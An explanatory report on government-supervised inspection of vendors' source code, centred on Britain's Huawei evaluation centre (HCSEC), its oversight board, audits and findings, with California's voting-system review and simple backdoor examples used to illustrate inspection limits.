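# Government-supervised inspection of vendors' source code, and what it shows about inspecting AI systems

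## What does it mean for a government to have a vendor's source code inspected?

Governments depend on software that private companies write, including office programs and the software inside telephone networks and voting machines. The companies generally keep their source code, the text of their programs, secret and deliver only the finished product. In a source code inspection, the vendor lets outsiders read the code so that a government can judge whether the product is safe to rely on. Fortune (2017) described the practice as "not uncommon" among major software firms with government contracts. The same idea could extend to AI systems, although an AI model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, rather than from code that people can read.

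Arrangements differ widely. In Britain, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei agreed with the government in 2010 to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but its staff's primary obligation was to satisfy GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* (2015). GCHQ chairs the Oversight Board, which the government set up in 2014.

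California's inspection was a single campaign. In 2007 Debra Bowen, who as Secretary of State was the state's chief elections official, ordered a "top-to-bottom review" of the voting systems the state had certified. The University of California assembled the review teams, according to the California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2007).

Two other vendors opened their code voluntarily. Microsoft (2003) announced a Government Security Program that let national governments read Windows source code for free. In October 2017, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab promised outside code review and three "transparency centres", secure sites where approved visitors may read a vendor's code (*Trust first*, 2017).

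### Source code, build and binary

Source code is the text that programmers write. A login check, in simplified notation, might look like this:

```
if password == stored_password:
    open_account()
else:
    refuse()
```

Even a reader who has never programmed can follow it: if the password that the visitor typed equals the one on file, open the account, and otherwise refuse. (A real system would compare scrambled versions of the two passwords, but the logic is the same.)

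A processor cannot run that text directly. The vendor first uses a build, a process with its own tools and settings, to turn the source code into a binary, the machine-readable program that a device runs. The binary usually no longer contains names such as `stored_password`, only a series of numbers that make the processor fetch two values from memory, compare them, and jump to one instruction or another. Specialists can work backwards from a binary to a rough account of what the program does. But Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) acknowledged in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, written for the US standards agency NIST, that nobody can examine binaries as thoroughly or efficiently as readable source code.

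The same source code can also yield different binaries under different build settings. For example, one setting may include a programmer's test feature that another leaves out. Inspectors who have read the source code therefore still need evidence that the device runs a program built from it (specialists call this binary equivalence).

### Vulnerabilities and backdoors

Suppose that someone changes the first line of the login check:

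```
if password == stored_password or password == "copperkettle":
```

Anyone who enters "copperkettle" in the login box can now open any account. This is a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, or a hidden behaviour, that someone put there on purpose. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* divides every backdoor into four components. Here, the login box is the input source, the comparison with "copperkettle" is the trigger, the step that admits the visitor is the payload, and the open account is the privileged state.

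A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. One of Thomas and Francillon's examples is also a password check. The program copies the user's name and password into an eighty-character space without checking that they fit. A longer entry overwrites neighbouring memory, which can hold the program's record of where to continue. An attacker who chooses the excess characters carefully can replace that record and make the program skip the check. Programmers have made this mistake innocently for decades, but one who wanted a secret way in could write identical code deliberately.

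Thomas and Francillon call the deliberate version a deniable backdoor, and say that no technical evidence separates it from an accident. Other evidence may help, such as who added the lines and when, whether the change had a legitimate purpose, or the fact that only one odd username leads to the faulty check. Weighing this evidence requires judgement about people. The eleven real backdoors in their table were less subtle. For example, one D-Link router skipped the login for any browser that identified itself with a particular string. But a collection of known backdoors will tend to leave out any that were taken for mistakes.

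An attempt to plant a backdoor in Linux, the widely used free operating system, shows how small the difference can be. In November 2003 an intruder added two lines to a copy of its source code. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that the lines looked like routine error checking, except that they contained `= 0` where a reader would expect `== 0`. The double sign would test whether the user's identity number is zero, but the single sign sets it to zero, the number of the "root" user, who may do anything on the machine. Larry McVoy, a developer, noticed the change because it lacked the usual record of approval. When a colleague on the developers' mailing list pointed out what the line did, McVoy (2003) replied, "Good eyes, I missed that."

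The break-in made it clear that the two lines in the Linux case were deliberate. If a trusted employee had submitted the same lines, they could have been a mistake. An inspector can therefore report with confidence that a product is unsafe without being able to tell whether its vendor is dishonest, which is often what the government most wants to know.

### What reading adds to testing

A buyer can learn a lot without seeing any code. In dynamic testing, a tester runs the program on many inputs and examines the outputs. Black and colleagues list its low number of false alarms as an advantage, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. The password "copperkettle" is one of about 95 million billion strings of twelve lower-case letters. A tester making a million guesses a second would need some 3,000 years to try them all, and the login check would work perfectly until the right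 one came up. Someone reading the source code would find the password on reaching the line that checks for it.

Access to the code also improves testing. Black and colleagues recommend that developers measure how much of a program their tests run and add cases until they cover at least 80 per cent. A tester who has the source code can see which parts no test has run and write the next test for them. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, calls a test "black-box" when the attackers see the product only as an ordinary customer would, and a review "white-box" when they also have the code and design documents.

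Reading source code can miss a deliberately hidden backdoor, however. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, who read the code of the voting-machine vendor Sequoia for California, warned in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (2007) that they were particularly unlikely to find a backdoor that a malicious programmer had disguised. In *California voting systems code review now released* (2007), Matt Blaze, who led the team, judged a properly disguised backdoor almost impossible to detect. A reader would catch "copperkettle", but the Linux line got past an expert who already knew that something was wrong with it.

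### How inspectors work

Manual reading is the oldest and slowest method. Blaze and colleagues estimate that a trained engineer can read roughly 100 lines an hour under the best conditions. Sequoia's system had more than 800,000 lines, so reading it all at that pace would take one person 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The eight reviewers had the code for six weeks. They chose the sections that mattered most to security and moved on from a section once they had found several related flaws there. They thought a manual review that found half of all the problems in a program would be doing very well.

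In static analysis, software does part of the reading. A scanner examines the code without running it and flags patterns that often signal trouble, such as copying text into a space without checking the text's length. In 2007 Blaze and colleagues found that such tools helped but produced many false alarms, caught only a small subset of security errors and did not work with every programming language. By 2014 HCSEC had built its own tools for Huawei's products. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, these included taint analysis, which follows data from an untrusted source to the places where it could do harm, and symbolic execution, which treats an input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out what value would send the program down a given path. Symbolic execution could in principle find the word "copperkettle" in the altered login check without anyone guessing it.

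Inspectors also read design documents and manuals, which describe what the system should do, so that they can compare the code with that description. In California, one set of teams studied the manufacturers' documentation along with reports from federal laboratories and earlier state tests.

A red team attacks the product to show what a real attacker could do. California adopted a demanding version, in which the attackers had the complete source code and working equipment and could assume the help of insiders at the vendor. They did not account for precautions that counties might take, according to the *Overview of Red Team Reports* by Matt Bishop, one of the review's two principal investigators. A red team can prove that a weakness can be exploited, which a reader of code can often only suspect. The California Secretary of State therefore had the code readers and the attackers pass leads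 to each other. This was especially important because, as Blaze recalled, the code readers worked in a locked room in Berkeley with no voting machines, while the hardware was in Sacramento.

### Four questions to put to any arrangement

The terms of an inspection can make the inspectors' skill useless. These terms determine who chooses what the inspectors examine, what they may see, who learns the results, and what must be done in response.

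A vendor that chose what to have inspected could direct inspectors to its best work. In California, the state drew up the list of systems and set their order by a public random draw, but it left out one paper-based system, Mark-A-Vote, partly because time and money were short.

Inspectors may have access to anything from selected files on a screen to the full source code, the build tools, working equipment and the engineers who wrote the program. Microsoft offered governments a code review tool, subject to licence restrictions. Blaze and colleagues had Sequoia's source code and some of its binaries but no complete build environment, so they could not compile the whole system.

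The results of an inspection can stay with a few people or reach the public. HCSEC's technical findings went to the British government, the network operators and Huawei, while the Oversight Board published a yearly report on the centre's work. California published its teams' reports, but the Sequoia reviewers put file names and line numbers in a confidential annex. Microsoft let each government decide whether to reveal its own participation.

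The consequences of inspection vary just as much. Bowen had to decide by a legal deadline of 3 August 2007 whether the systems would keep their certification for the next year's elections. The Oversight Board advised Britain's National Security Adviser, who could then choose whether to reassure ministers and Parliament. Microsoft's announcement said governments could give feedback to its staff, but it did not commit the company to act on it.

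### Compulsory, negotiated and voluntary access

The answers depend a great deal on why the vendor opened its code. In California, the state could require it. State law, and agreements that many vendors had signed to win certification, allowed the Secretary of State to review a voting system at any time and charge the vendor for the review. The state estimated the cost at about $262,000 a system and billed the vendor for half. A vendor that refused faced decertification, meaning the state would withdraw its approval to use the system in elections. According to a later order of the California Secretary of State, then-Secretary Bowen rescinded approval of ES&S's InkaVote Plus system in August 2007 because the company had not complied with the conditions of that approval. ES&S eventually submitted the system for review.

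Huawei wanted to keep supplying British networks and the government wanted assurance about the risks, so they negotiated terms that included inspection. Such an arrangement needs the vendor's continuing cooperation, but that cooperation can also widen access. A British government review in 2013 concluded that a centre inside the company was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers.

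Microsoft and Kaspersky volunteered, so each wrote the rules of its own programme. Both had commercial reasons to do so. Microsoft's announcement quoted a Russian signatory who said that the lack of source code had limited Russian authorities' desire to buy Microsoft's products. Kaspersky made its offer a month after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its software, and Dark Reading's *Kaspersky Lab Offers Up its Source Code for Inspection* (2017) described the company as under "intense political and market pressure". Vendors in all four cases faced commercial pressure, but they stood to lose different things by refusing. A voting-machine maker in California could have lost approval for equipment that counties had already bought. Huawei would have risked its future British contracts, and Microsoft some sales to wary governments.

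## How did Britain arrange the inspection of Huawei's code?

Huawei's equipment was already running in British networks when the government negotiated access to its code. In 2003 BT, the company responsible for much of Britain's telephone network, invited bids for a £10 billion upgrade and told government officials that Huawei was interested. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies and can see classified evidence, later reported in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that the officials first concluded they had no legal means of stopping BT from choosing Huawei. The officials later acknowledged that they did have the means, under the Telecommunications Act 1984, which let the government direct BT not to use a supplier and require access to software source code. But using these powers would have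 obliged the government to compensate BT for its losses, which officials thought might reach hundreds of millions of pounds. They also feared diplomatic and trade consequences.

In 2004 the government's Intelligence and Security Co-ordinator told BT that awarding the contract was a commercial decision for the company. BT gave Huawei the contract in December 2005, nine months after a government security body had advised network operators against using equipment from untrusted suppliers. Nobody told ministers about the security concerns until January 2006. Officials had a legal route to source code but did not use it. By the time the government proposed an inspection centre, BT had been installing Huawei's equipment for three years.

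At first BT and GCHQ managed the risk between them. They designed the network to make Huawei's equipment hard to exploit, and BT set up its own security teams. As other operators began to buy from Huawei, the government wanted protection that covered them too. It raised its concerns with Huawei's British subsidiary in February 2010 and proposed an evaluation centre. Huawei agreed in writing, and the centre, HCSEC, opened that November. GCHQ expected the centre to concentrate on updates, where it thought an attacker was most likely to hide malicious code, and to take random samples of new products.

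The inspectors did not have all the code they needed when the centre opened. Huawei's headquarters was reluctant to let its product code and the underlying platform code leave China, and HCSEC downloaded the first platform code only in March 2012. GCHQ called this a "major issue". It also told the committee that senior Huawei staff had sometimes objected to the overheads of the arrangement. Operators were not obliged to use the centre, and three of the five that bought Huawei equipment did so.

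### The charge of self-policing

The committee had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. When it asked, it learned that Huawei employed the staff and controlled the centre. In its June 2013 report, the committee objected to "Huawei effectively policing themselves" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead.

GCHQ had defended the arrangement in its evidence. The centre's director was a former GCHQ deputy director whom the agency trusted, and he alone controlled the centre's hiring and budget. GCHQ also argued that employees could change Huawei's engineering, which outside contractors such as EWA Canada had lacked the influence to do. Employees could also use Huawei's internal defect database, which the company almost never opened to third parties.

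None of this persuaded the committee. It pointed out that GCHQ had compared Huawei employees with contractors, when the alternative was GCHQ's own staff. It also argued that if Huawei occasionally gave outsiders limited access to the database, the need for access was a poor reason to let Huawei run the centre. Better engineering, it added, would not protect Britain against deliberate vulnerabilities. If GCHQ could not employ the staff, the committee wanted it at least to formally oversee and audit the centre's work, and wanted the government to help choose the staff.

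The government chose the fallback option. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, visited the centre, interviewed the people involved and examined documents. The summary of his review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), acknowledged that Huawei's role as employer "appeared to create conflicts of interest" but said Huawei should remain the employer. Darroch gave two reasons that the committee had not considered. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of its own suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone outside the company. And if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its British customers, taxpayers might become liable for commercial losses.

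The point about suppliers is a better answer to the committee than GCHQ's, because government employees might have struggled to see some of the material at all. The point about taxpayers has nothing to do with the quality of the inspection. Darroch also judged that Huawei's cooperation had become exemplary after "initial teething problems". He recommended that GCHQ take the lead in appointing the centre's senior staff, that an Oversight Board supervise the centre, and that independent auditors check its independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

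### Who did the inspecting

HCSEC's staff worked for Huawei but held Developed Vetting, the security clearance that members of the British intelligence services must have. The government carried out the vetting, which typically took six months. Until it was complete, new recruits worked under escort and on probation. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* recorded that three recruits had failed the vetting and left the centre. Another recruit failed the following year.

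The clearance made it hard to recruit people. Between April and December 2015, HCSEC received 359 applications and held 29 face-to-face interviews, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*. Nine people accepted offers, but one withdrew before starting. Recruitment agencies put forward 67 candidates who did not meet even the preliminary requirements for clearance. A few recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire. The centre still grew, from 22 people in January 2013 to 38 at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of 2020.

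GCHQ led senior appointments, but neither it nor Huawei could appoint anyone alone. A memorandum attached to the Oversight Board's terms of reference covered three posts: managing director, technical director, and director of solutions and programmes. GCHQ chaired the selection panel, but GCHQ and Huawei had to agree unanimously on the candidate, and Huawei set the terms of employment. The HCSEC Oversight Board described the first such appointment in 2015. Huawei drafted the job specification and GCHQ agreed it. Two GCHQ officials and Huawei's global cyber security officer then interviewed three candidates and chose David Pollington, who had spent twelve years at Microsoft. Pollington travelled to Shenzhen, where Huawei ratified the appointment. The government thought the process had taken too long.

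### From work programme to findings

Each year's programme covered the products that carried the most risk, as agreed by the network operators, HCSEC and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that took over its side of the arrangement. They decided jointly, partly to stop any one operator from filling the schedule with its own equipment. One of two technical directors at the NCSC then signed off the programme, and the NCSC had to approve any changes during the year. By 2017 the NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.

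HCSEC then requested what it needed from Huawei, which had 30 days to deliver source code and 12 weeks to deliver hardware, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. The material went to a secure building in Banbury. British security teams checked that the building was suitable for sensitive government work, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code.

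The inspectors did two main kinds of work. In a product evaluation they examined one product in isolation, usually without knowing how an operator would use it. In a solution evaluation they examined several products as a particular operator had connected them, which can expose a weakness that no single product has. The Oversight Board's reports give these totals:

| Year | Staff | Product evaluations completed | Solution evaluations completed |
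|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 2015 | 30 (early 2016) | 10 | 4 |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 |

Product evaluations rose more than eightfold in five years, while the staff grew by little more than half. The earlier and later evaluations may not have been equally thorough, because in 2015 HCSEC planned to give product testing to ordinary software testers with automated tools so that its specialists could concentrate on deeper work. Evaluations fell in 2020 because staff could do the core work only inside the secure building, and the pandemic limited how many could be there at once.

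The operators had to decide for themselves what to do about the risks that HCSEC found in their networks. Huawei's developers received more than 100 reports on security measurements and worrying practices in 2014 alone. The inspectors also helped the developers correct faults, because one of the four objectives the Oversight Board gave them was to help Huawei improve its engineering. In later years they assessed in writing whether the corrections had worked. Because they had helped with those corrections, they had a reason to hope for favourable results besides being employed by Huawei.

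### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board's job was to ensure that HCSEC was competent and independent. Its chair came from GCHQ, and its deputy chair was Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei's main board in China. In its first year, six of the Board's eleven members came from government, three from Huawei, including HCSEC's managing director, and two from the operators BT and Vodafone. By 2019 Huawei's British communications director had joined, and the Board had five members from government, four from Huawei and two from the operators. The operators' representatives sat as individual experts and had to leave any discussion in which their companies had a commercial interest.

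The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the right to decide if members disagreed, so Huawei could argue against a conclusion but not block it. Huawei had more power over the Board's terms of reference. By 2019, every member had to confirm any amendment to them in writing, which on its face gave Huawei a veto.

The Board's authority was also narrow. It considered only products relevant to British national security, and the NCSC alone decided which products those were. It took no part in HCSEC's daily work and had no say in what the operators bought. Members could not disclose information without its owner's written consent, and the Board took account of Huawei's views on what was commercially sensitive. Its yearly reports were still detailed. All members agreed to the reports of 2015, 2016 and 2018 to 2021, none of which had a confidential annex.

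### The yearly audit

The Board hired the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to check HCSEC's independence. The government paid for the audit, but the chair and the Huawei deputy chair both had to agree on the auditor. GCHQ had approached three firms before the Board awarded the first contract in 2014, and Ernst & Young was still doing the work seven audits later. It used ISAE 3000, an international standard flexible enough to cover the unusual question of whether a subsidiary could act independently of its parent company.

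The auditors, who in later years all held Developed Vetting themselves, examined the areas where Huawei might apply pressure: budgets, personnel, purchasing, the planning of evaluations, the reporting of results, and cooperation from the rest of Huawei. They did not assess the inspectors' skill or the quality of their tests, which the NCSC reviewed separately. They also did not examine who could enter the building or get into its computer systems.

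The Board also told the auditors not to consider whether the overall model was appropriate. The audit could therefore establish whether the arrangement was working as Huawei and the government had agreed in 2010, but not whether they should have agreed to it, the question the committee had asked in 2013. The NCSC was hardly a neutral judge of that question either, because it had a large part in the strategy that HCSEC served, it approved the programme and assessed the staff, and its chief executive chaired the Board.

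Within those limits, the auditors did find out how the bonuses of HCSEC's staff were set. In January 2013 GCHQ had assured the committee that the centre managed its technical staff entirely by itself, and that no Chinese national had any say in their pay or bonuses. The first audit found that Huawei UK's senior management had been calculating the bonuses, using the company's criteria, and that HCSEC's managers heard the amounts only after Huawei had issued them. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since Huawei UK's managers need not have been Chinese, but a reader of GCHQ's evidence would not have guessed that the bonuses were set this way. After the audit, HCSEC's managers could review the bonuses before they became final.

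The first audit also found four people working without full clearance because of a backlog in government vetting, and gaps in the budget paperwork. The Board rated all three weaknesses as low risks. In later audits, the auditors reported four low-priority findings in 2016, two in 2018 and one in 2019, along with advisory notes on matters such as cleaners and incomplete records. In 2020 they again had no major concerns.

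Huawei's deliveries to HCSEC were repeatedly late. The auditors first raised the problem as advice, in the audit that the HCSEC Oversight Board published in 2018, and made it a formal finding the next year. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the hardware for six of HCSEC's nine requests in 2020 arrived after the 12-week limit. The Board said that it expected improvement but could accept small deviations, because the delays had not affected the centre's work. HCSEC's schedule allowed for some late deliveries, and its staff had seen no need to escalate them. The time limits were meant to prevent Huawei from slowing an inspection by holding back equipment, but Huawei kept missing them for years, and the Board reported no penalty.

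The same audit found that the letter of authority from Huawei to HCSEC's managing director had lapsed. The letter delegated control over money, staff and purchasing. The 2020 letter expired on 20 December, and Huawei had not replaced it when the auditors checked, though it had by the time the Board reported in June 2021. The Board concluded that the gap had done no harm, but the director's independence from headquarters evidently depended on headquarters continuing to renew the letter.

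### What the vendor's control affected

Commsrisk, a website about risk in the telecoms business, described HCSEC's work as a "supposedly independent assessment" that Huawei paid for. The Board's verdicts are the best evidence that the work was independent. In 2018 the Board said for the first time that it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment, and in 2019 it reported serious and systematic defects in the company's engineering, based on HCSEC's work. Huawei's own executives on the Board endorsed both reports. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* said that the company's arrangement with the government was still working properly. Inspectors controlled by Huawei seem unlikely to have produced evidence so damaging to their employer while several governments were deciding whether to trust it.

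Huawei also had a commercial reason not to interfere with HCSEC's staff. The committee had noticed in 2013 that the company wanted to prove itself to other governments, and a centre that only praised its products would have proved little. That incentive is weaker when a finding would suggest bad faith and not just bad engineering. The 2018 and 2019 reports show that the staff were willing to expose their employer's poor work, but the arrangement has not been tested with evidence of a deliberate backdoor, which was the committee's greater worry.

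Huawei's control over which code the inspectors received caused more trouble than its control over their salaries. Before 2017, its headquarters extracted only a subset of the source code from its archives to send to Banbury. The Board agreed a timetable for Huawei to deliver the code again, and Huawei did so by December 2017. HCSEC found that every new package contained more code than the old one. The Board had therefore probably relied in part on incomplete material when it declared in 2015 and 2016 that the risks were sufficiently mitigated.

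Making the inspectors GCHQ employees, as the committee wanted, would have solved only some of these problems. Huawei would no longer have set bonuses or renewed a letter of authority, but it would still have supplied the code and the hardware. The inspectors might also have found it harder to notice what was missing without the access that Huawei's employees had.

A clearer case of interference with the choice of products came in 2020. The NCSC was supposed to have sole discretion over what HCSEC examined, but the Board disclosed in its 2021 report that "a contractual matter" had limited that discretion in practice. It attributed the matter to uncertainty about a telecoms security bill then before Parliament, and did not identify the contract or the products. In the same report, it said it was satisfied that HCSEC had been operationally independent throughout the year. The auditors' evidence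 supports that judgement on budgets and staffing, but independence in those areas does not guarantee that an inspector can examine what it wants to. The Board repeated three times that nothing should constrain the NCSC's choice, legally or practically, and recorded that Huawei understood its position.

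## What did the inspectors find in Huawei's code, and did it improve?

By 2020 Huawei was repairing the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported to it, but the inspectors kept finding the same kinds of problems. The Oversight Board had at first been satisfied that the risks were under control. It became less confident as it learned how Huawei wrote and maintained its software:

| Report | Conclusion about the risks | Assessment of Huawei's engineering |
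|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sufficiently mitigated | Standards starting to rise |
| 2016 | Sufficiently mitigated | Improving, but below industry good practice |
| 2017 | Sufficiently mitigated | Huawei could not reliably build the same binary twice |
| 2018 | Limited assurance | Repeated critical shortfalls |
| 2019 | Limited assurance | No material progress |
| 2020 | Limited assurance | Limited progress |
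| 2021 | No level of assurance given in the summary | Individual faults fixed, but no overall improvement |

### Why the verdict changed

The HCSEC Oversight Board first judged the risks "sufficiently mitigated" in March 2015. It did so again in 2016 and, according to the UK Government's summary of the next report, in 2017.

The HCSEC Oversight Board had known about many of the faults in Huawei's code for years before its verdict changed in 2018. In 2016 the Board praised a marked reduction in basic errors since HCSEC opened, but it also described heavily duplicated code, and functions that copied text without limiting its length. HCSEC had found some vulnerabilities with publicly available scanners. Three of its discoveries in 2015 were serious enough to require intervention in working networks. In 2016 HCSEC also wrote a report for the government on Huawei's poor control of its source code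 and build tools. Huawei rejected the findings, but inspectors found the same problems across its product lines two years later.

The HCSEC Oversight Board lowered its verdict in 2018 for two main reasons. HCSEC could not trace the code it inspected to the programs running in British networks. NCSC officials also discovered, on a visit to Huawei's headquarters in September 2017, that the company did not properly control some security-critical software from other firms. Support for that software would end in 2020, although Huawei often planned to support the products containing it for longer.

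These discoveries undermined the assumption that Huawei followed good engineering practice. The government relied on that assumption because the inspectors, fewer than forty people, could not read all the code in the products Huawei sold in Britain. If HCSEC found a flaw in one product, for example, Huawei was supposed to correct it wherever else it occurred. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that it was hard to be confident Huawei did this even between different builds of its software.

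The Board gave only limited assurance about the equipment already in British networks. It could give that much only because HCSEC had come to understand the defects fairly well, so the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair them in an emergency. The Board warned that new products would be harder to manage, but it did not think the networks had become more vulnerable.

The number of vulnerabilities is a poor guide to whether the code improved. HCSEC completed 27 product evaluations in 2017 and 39 in 2018, when it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought this was broadly in line with earlier years, given the extra evaluations. In 2019 HCSEC completed 42 evaluations and reported significantly more problems. The NCSC attributed the rise to HCSEC's growing effectiveness and some particularly badly written components, not to a further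 decline in Huawei's products, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). In 2020 the pandemic cut the number of evaluations to 24. A better test is to examine the same product before and after the vendor has tried to improve it, which HCSEC did in 2018.

### Two versions of a 4G base station

A base station connects mobile phones by radio to an operator's network. In June 2018 the Board met at Huawei's Shanghai site and asked HCSEC to compare two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The later version was supposed to include all the company's improvements, so on average it should have been clearly better.

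One part of the comparison concerned OpenSSL, a free library of code that many programs use to encrypt their connections. It often handles data from strangers, so a flaw in it can let an attacker in. When its developers correct a flaw, every company that uses the library needs to install the new release. This is fairly easy for a company that keeps one copy in a central place. Huawei's programmers had copied the library, or pieces of it, all over the base station's code:

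| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies of OpenSSL | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Releases from which small fragments remained | 10 | 10 |

Huawei had removed more than 90 per cent of the full and partial copies of OpenSSL. But the later version still appeared to contain code with ten published OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006, which attackers could look up rather than having to discover. It also still contained the small fragments, along with OpenSSL files that Huawei had altered. These are easy to miss in an update because programmers can't simply replace them with the latest release.

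In Shanghai, NCSC officials saw the cause of this disorder. Huawei presented its process for managing outside components and some evidence that its staff followed it. The officials then chose one component themselves, OpenSSL, and had queries run on Huawei's live development database. They found that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known vulnerabilities. If the officials had relied on the examples Huawei had prepared, they might have left with a much better impression.

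### Unsafe functions with safe names

HCSEC also examined how the base station's programs copied data in memory. The C programming language offers a basic function for this, and there are safer alternatives:

```
memcpy(dest, src, count)
memcpy_s(dest, destMax, src, count)
```

The first function copies `count` bytes from `src` to `dest` whether or not they fit. Any excess overwrites neighbouring memory, as in the earlier password example. The second function also receives `destMax`, the size of the destination, and will not copy more than that. An unsafe call is not always a vulnerability, but its safety depends on the programmer having checked the length correctly beforehand. Huawei's own coding rules prohibited the unsafe functions.

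The inspectors counted the calls on one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources. They found more than 5,000 calls to safe functions of this type and more than 600 to unsafe ones, so about 11 per cent were unsafe. The unsafe share was 22 per cent for functions that copy text (over 400 unsafe calls and more than 1,400 safe ones) and 9 per cent for functions that assemble formatted text (almost 200 unsafe and more than 2,000 safe). In total, the board made roughly 1,200 unsafe calls. Huawei had reduced its use of unsafe functions since the earlier version, but the HCSEC Oversight Board still considered that use extensive.

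The source code also contained lines such as this:

```
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)
```

This is a macro, an instruction to replace one piece of text with another before the build turns the code into a binary. Suppose a programmer writes the following line elsewhere:

```
SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(name, 80, input, length)
```

The macro changes the line to `memcpy(name, input, length)`, which has no limit on the bytes it copies into `name`, though a reader will think the program never copies more than 80. To notice this, the reader has to find the macro, which could be in a different file, and compare its two halves.

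HCSEC counted these calls as unsafe because it worked from the binary, where the build had replaced the misleading names. The inspectors also found a subtler kind of macro that did call the safe function, but gave it the length of the data as the size of the destination. The function compared a number with itself, so the data always appeared to fit. These calls look safe in a binary, so 11 per cent may be an underestimate.

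The Board suggested that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". A more innocent explanation is that programmers wrote the macros as a stopgap while replacing the old functions. Either way, Huawei's managers could have wrongly believed that their staff were obeying the coding rules. HCSEC also found that developers had inappropriately silenced warnings from static analysis tools, which could have hidden other vulnerabilities.

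### The ageing operating system

The third-party software that alarmed the NCSC in 2017 included an old real-time operating system, which runs the other programs on a circuit board. All the programs on such a board shared the same memory and privileges, as was common when the system was designed, so an attacker who broke into any one of them could take over the rest.

Huawei bought extended support from the supplier. This would provide fixes for newly discovered flaws but leave the design unchanged. The company also had its own operating system, based on Linux. In 2018 the NCSC did not have enough evidence to judge that system's quality, and in 2019 it found Huawei's plans for maintaining it unsustainable. Some boards had too little memory or processing power for the necessary changes, so the operators would have to replace those boards.

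Huawei had not identified the problem itself, and 18 months passed before repairs began in the networks. By December 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, bringing the total to 52 per cent, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. A further 23 per cent left the repair programme unfixed because they had reached the end of their supported life. The remaining 25 per cent still needed work at the start of 2021.

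The Board called this progress "remarkable" because engineers often had to visit the circuit boards in person during a pandemic. The work was on the schedule Huawei had agreed with the operators. Even so, the Board said a risk on a national scale remained.

### A flaw of national significance

HCSEC normally reported a vulnerability to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. In rare cases, when a flaw was of national significance, it could delay giving the full details to Huawei, which employed the inspectors, so that Britain could protect its networks first. The HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed that this happened in 2019.

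The Board did not say which flaw this was, but in the same report it described critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-access equipment, which connects customers' lines to the network. The code that interpreted incoming messages from users was particularly bad, and the old operating system lacked modern defences that could have limited the damage. British operators had to take "extraordinary action" to reduce the risk.

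Huawei fixed the specific vulnerabilities by the agreed deadline, but in doing so it added a command that could switch off the product's extra layers of protection. The HCSEC Oversight Board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC had also required Huawei to completely rewrite the message-handling code and redesign the product's security. Huawei updated much of the code but did not complete the rewrite, and it promised to finish the redesign by June 2020. A year after that date, the Board reported that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities and rewritten some of the code, which HCSEC had examined again.

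### Rejected plans and a $2 billion promise

In September 2018 the Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair one product, and the 4G base station was eventually chosen. It gave the company until 19 October and then an extra week. Most of Huawei's document was a security analysis of the base station's functions, drawn mainly from an American government guide. Huawei acknowledged the problems the inspectors had found, but mostly described its existing processes and what they were supposed to achieve. The NCSC and the operators found the plan unacceptable. They gave Huawei another four weeks, but its next presentation showed no substantive progress.

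The NCSC then wrote to Huawei asking it to repair the equipment already in Britain and to make wider changes to how it developed software. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming its engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board welcomed the money but called it "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". Huawei also called it an "initial budget", and said it had developed a high-level plan. The NCSC's technical director thought five years was roughly the best anyone could hope for.

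A year later the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan or a reasonable breakdown of how Huawei would spend the $2 billion. The Board had no authority over the company's worldwide programme, so it could only look for the effects in products sold to Britain, where the results were mixed. Huawei had simplified the build process for certain products, removed some duplicate components and fixed most of the individual faults from earlier quality reports. Its 5G products were slightly better than its 4G ones.

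The Board called such improvements "point-fixes" and wanted evidence that Huawei had changed its general practice. A vendor can improve what its inspectors measure without getting better at writing software. If HCSEC counts copies of OpenSSL in a base station, for example, Huawei can delete copies from that base station. The fixed-access equipment was a fairer test, because it had gone through the transformation programme before HCSEC found the critical vulnerabilities. Huawei's corrections then introduced another serious problem.

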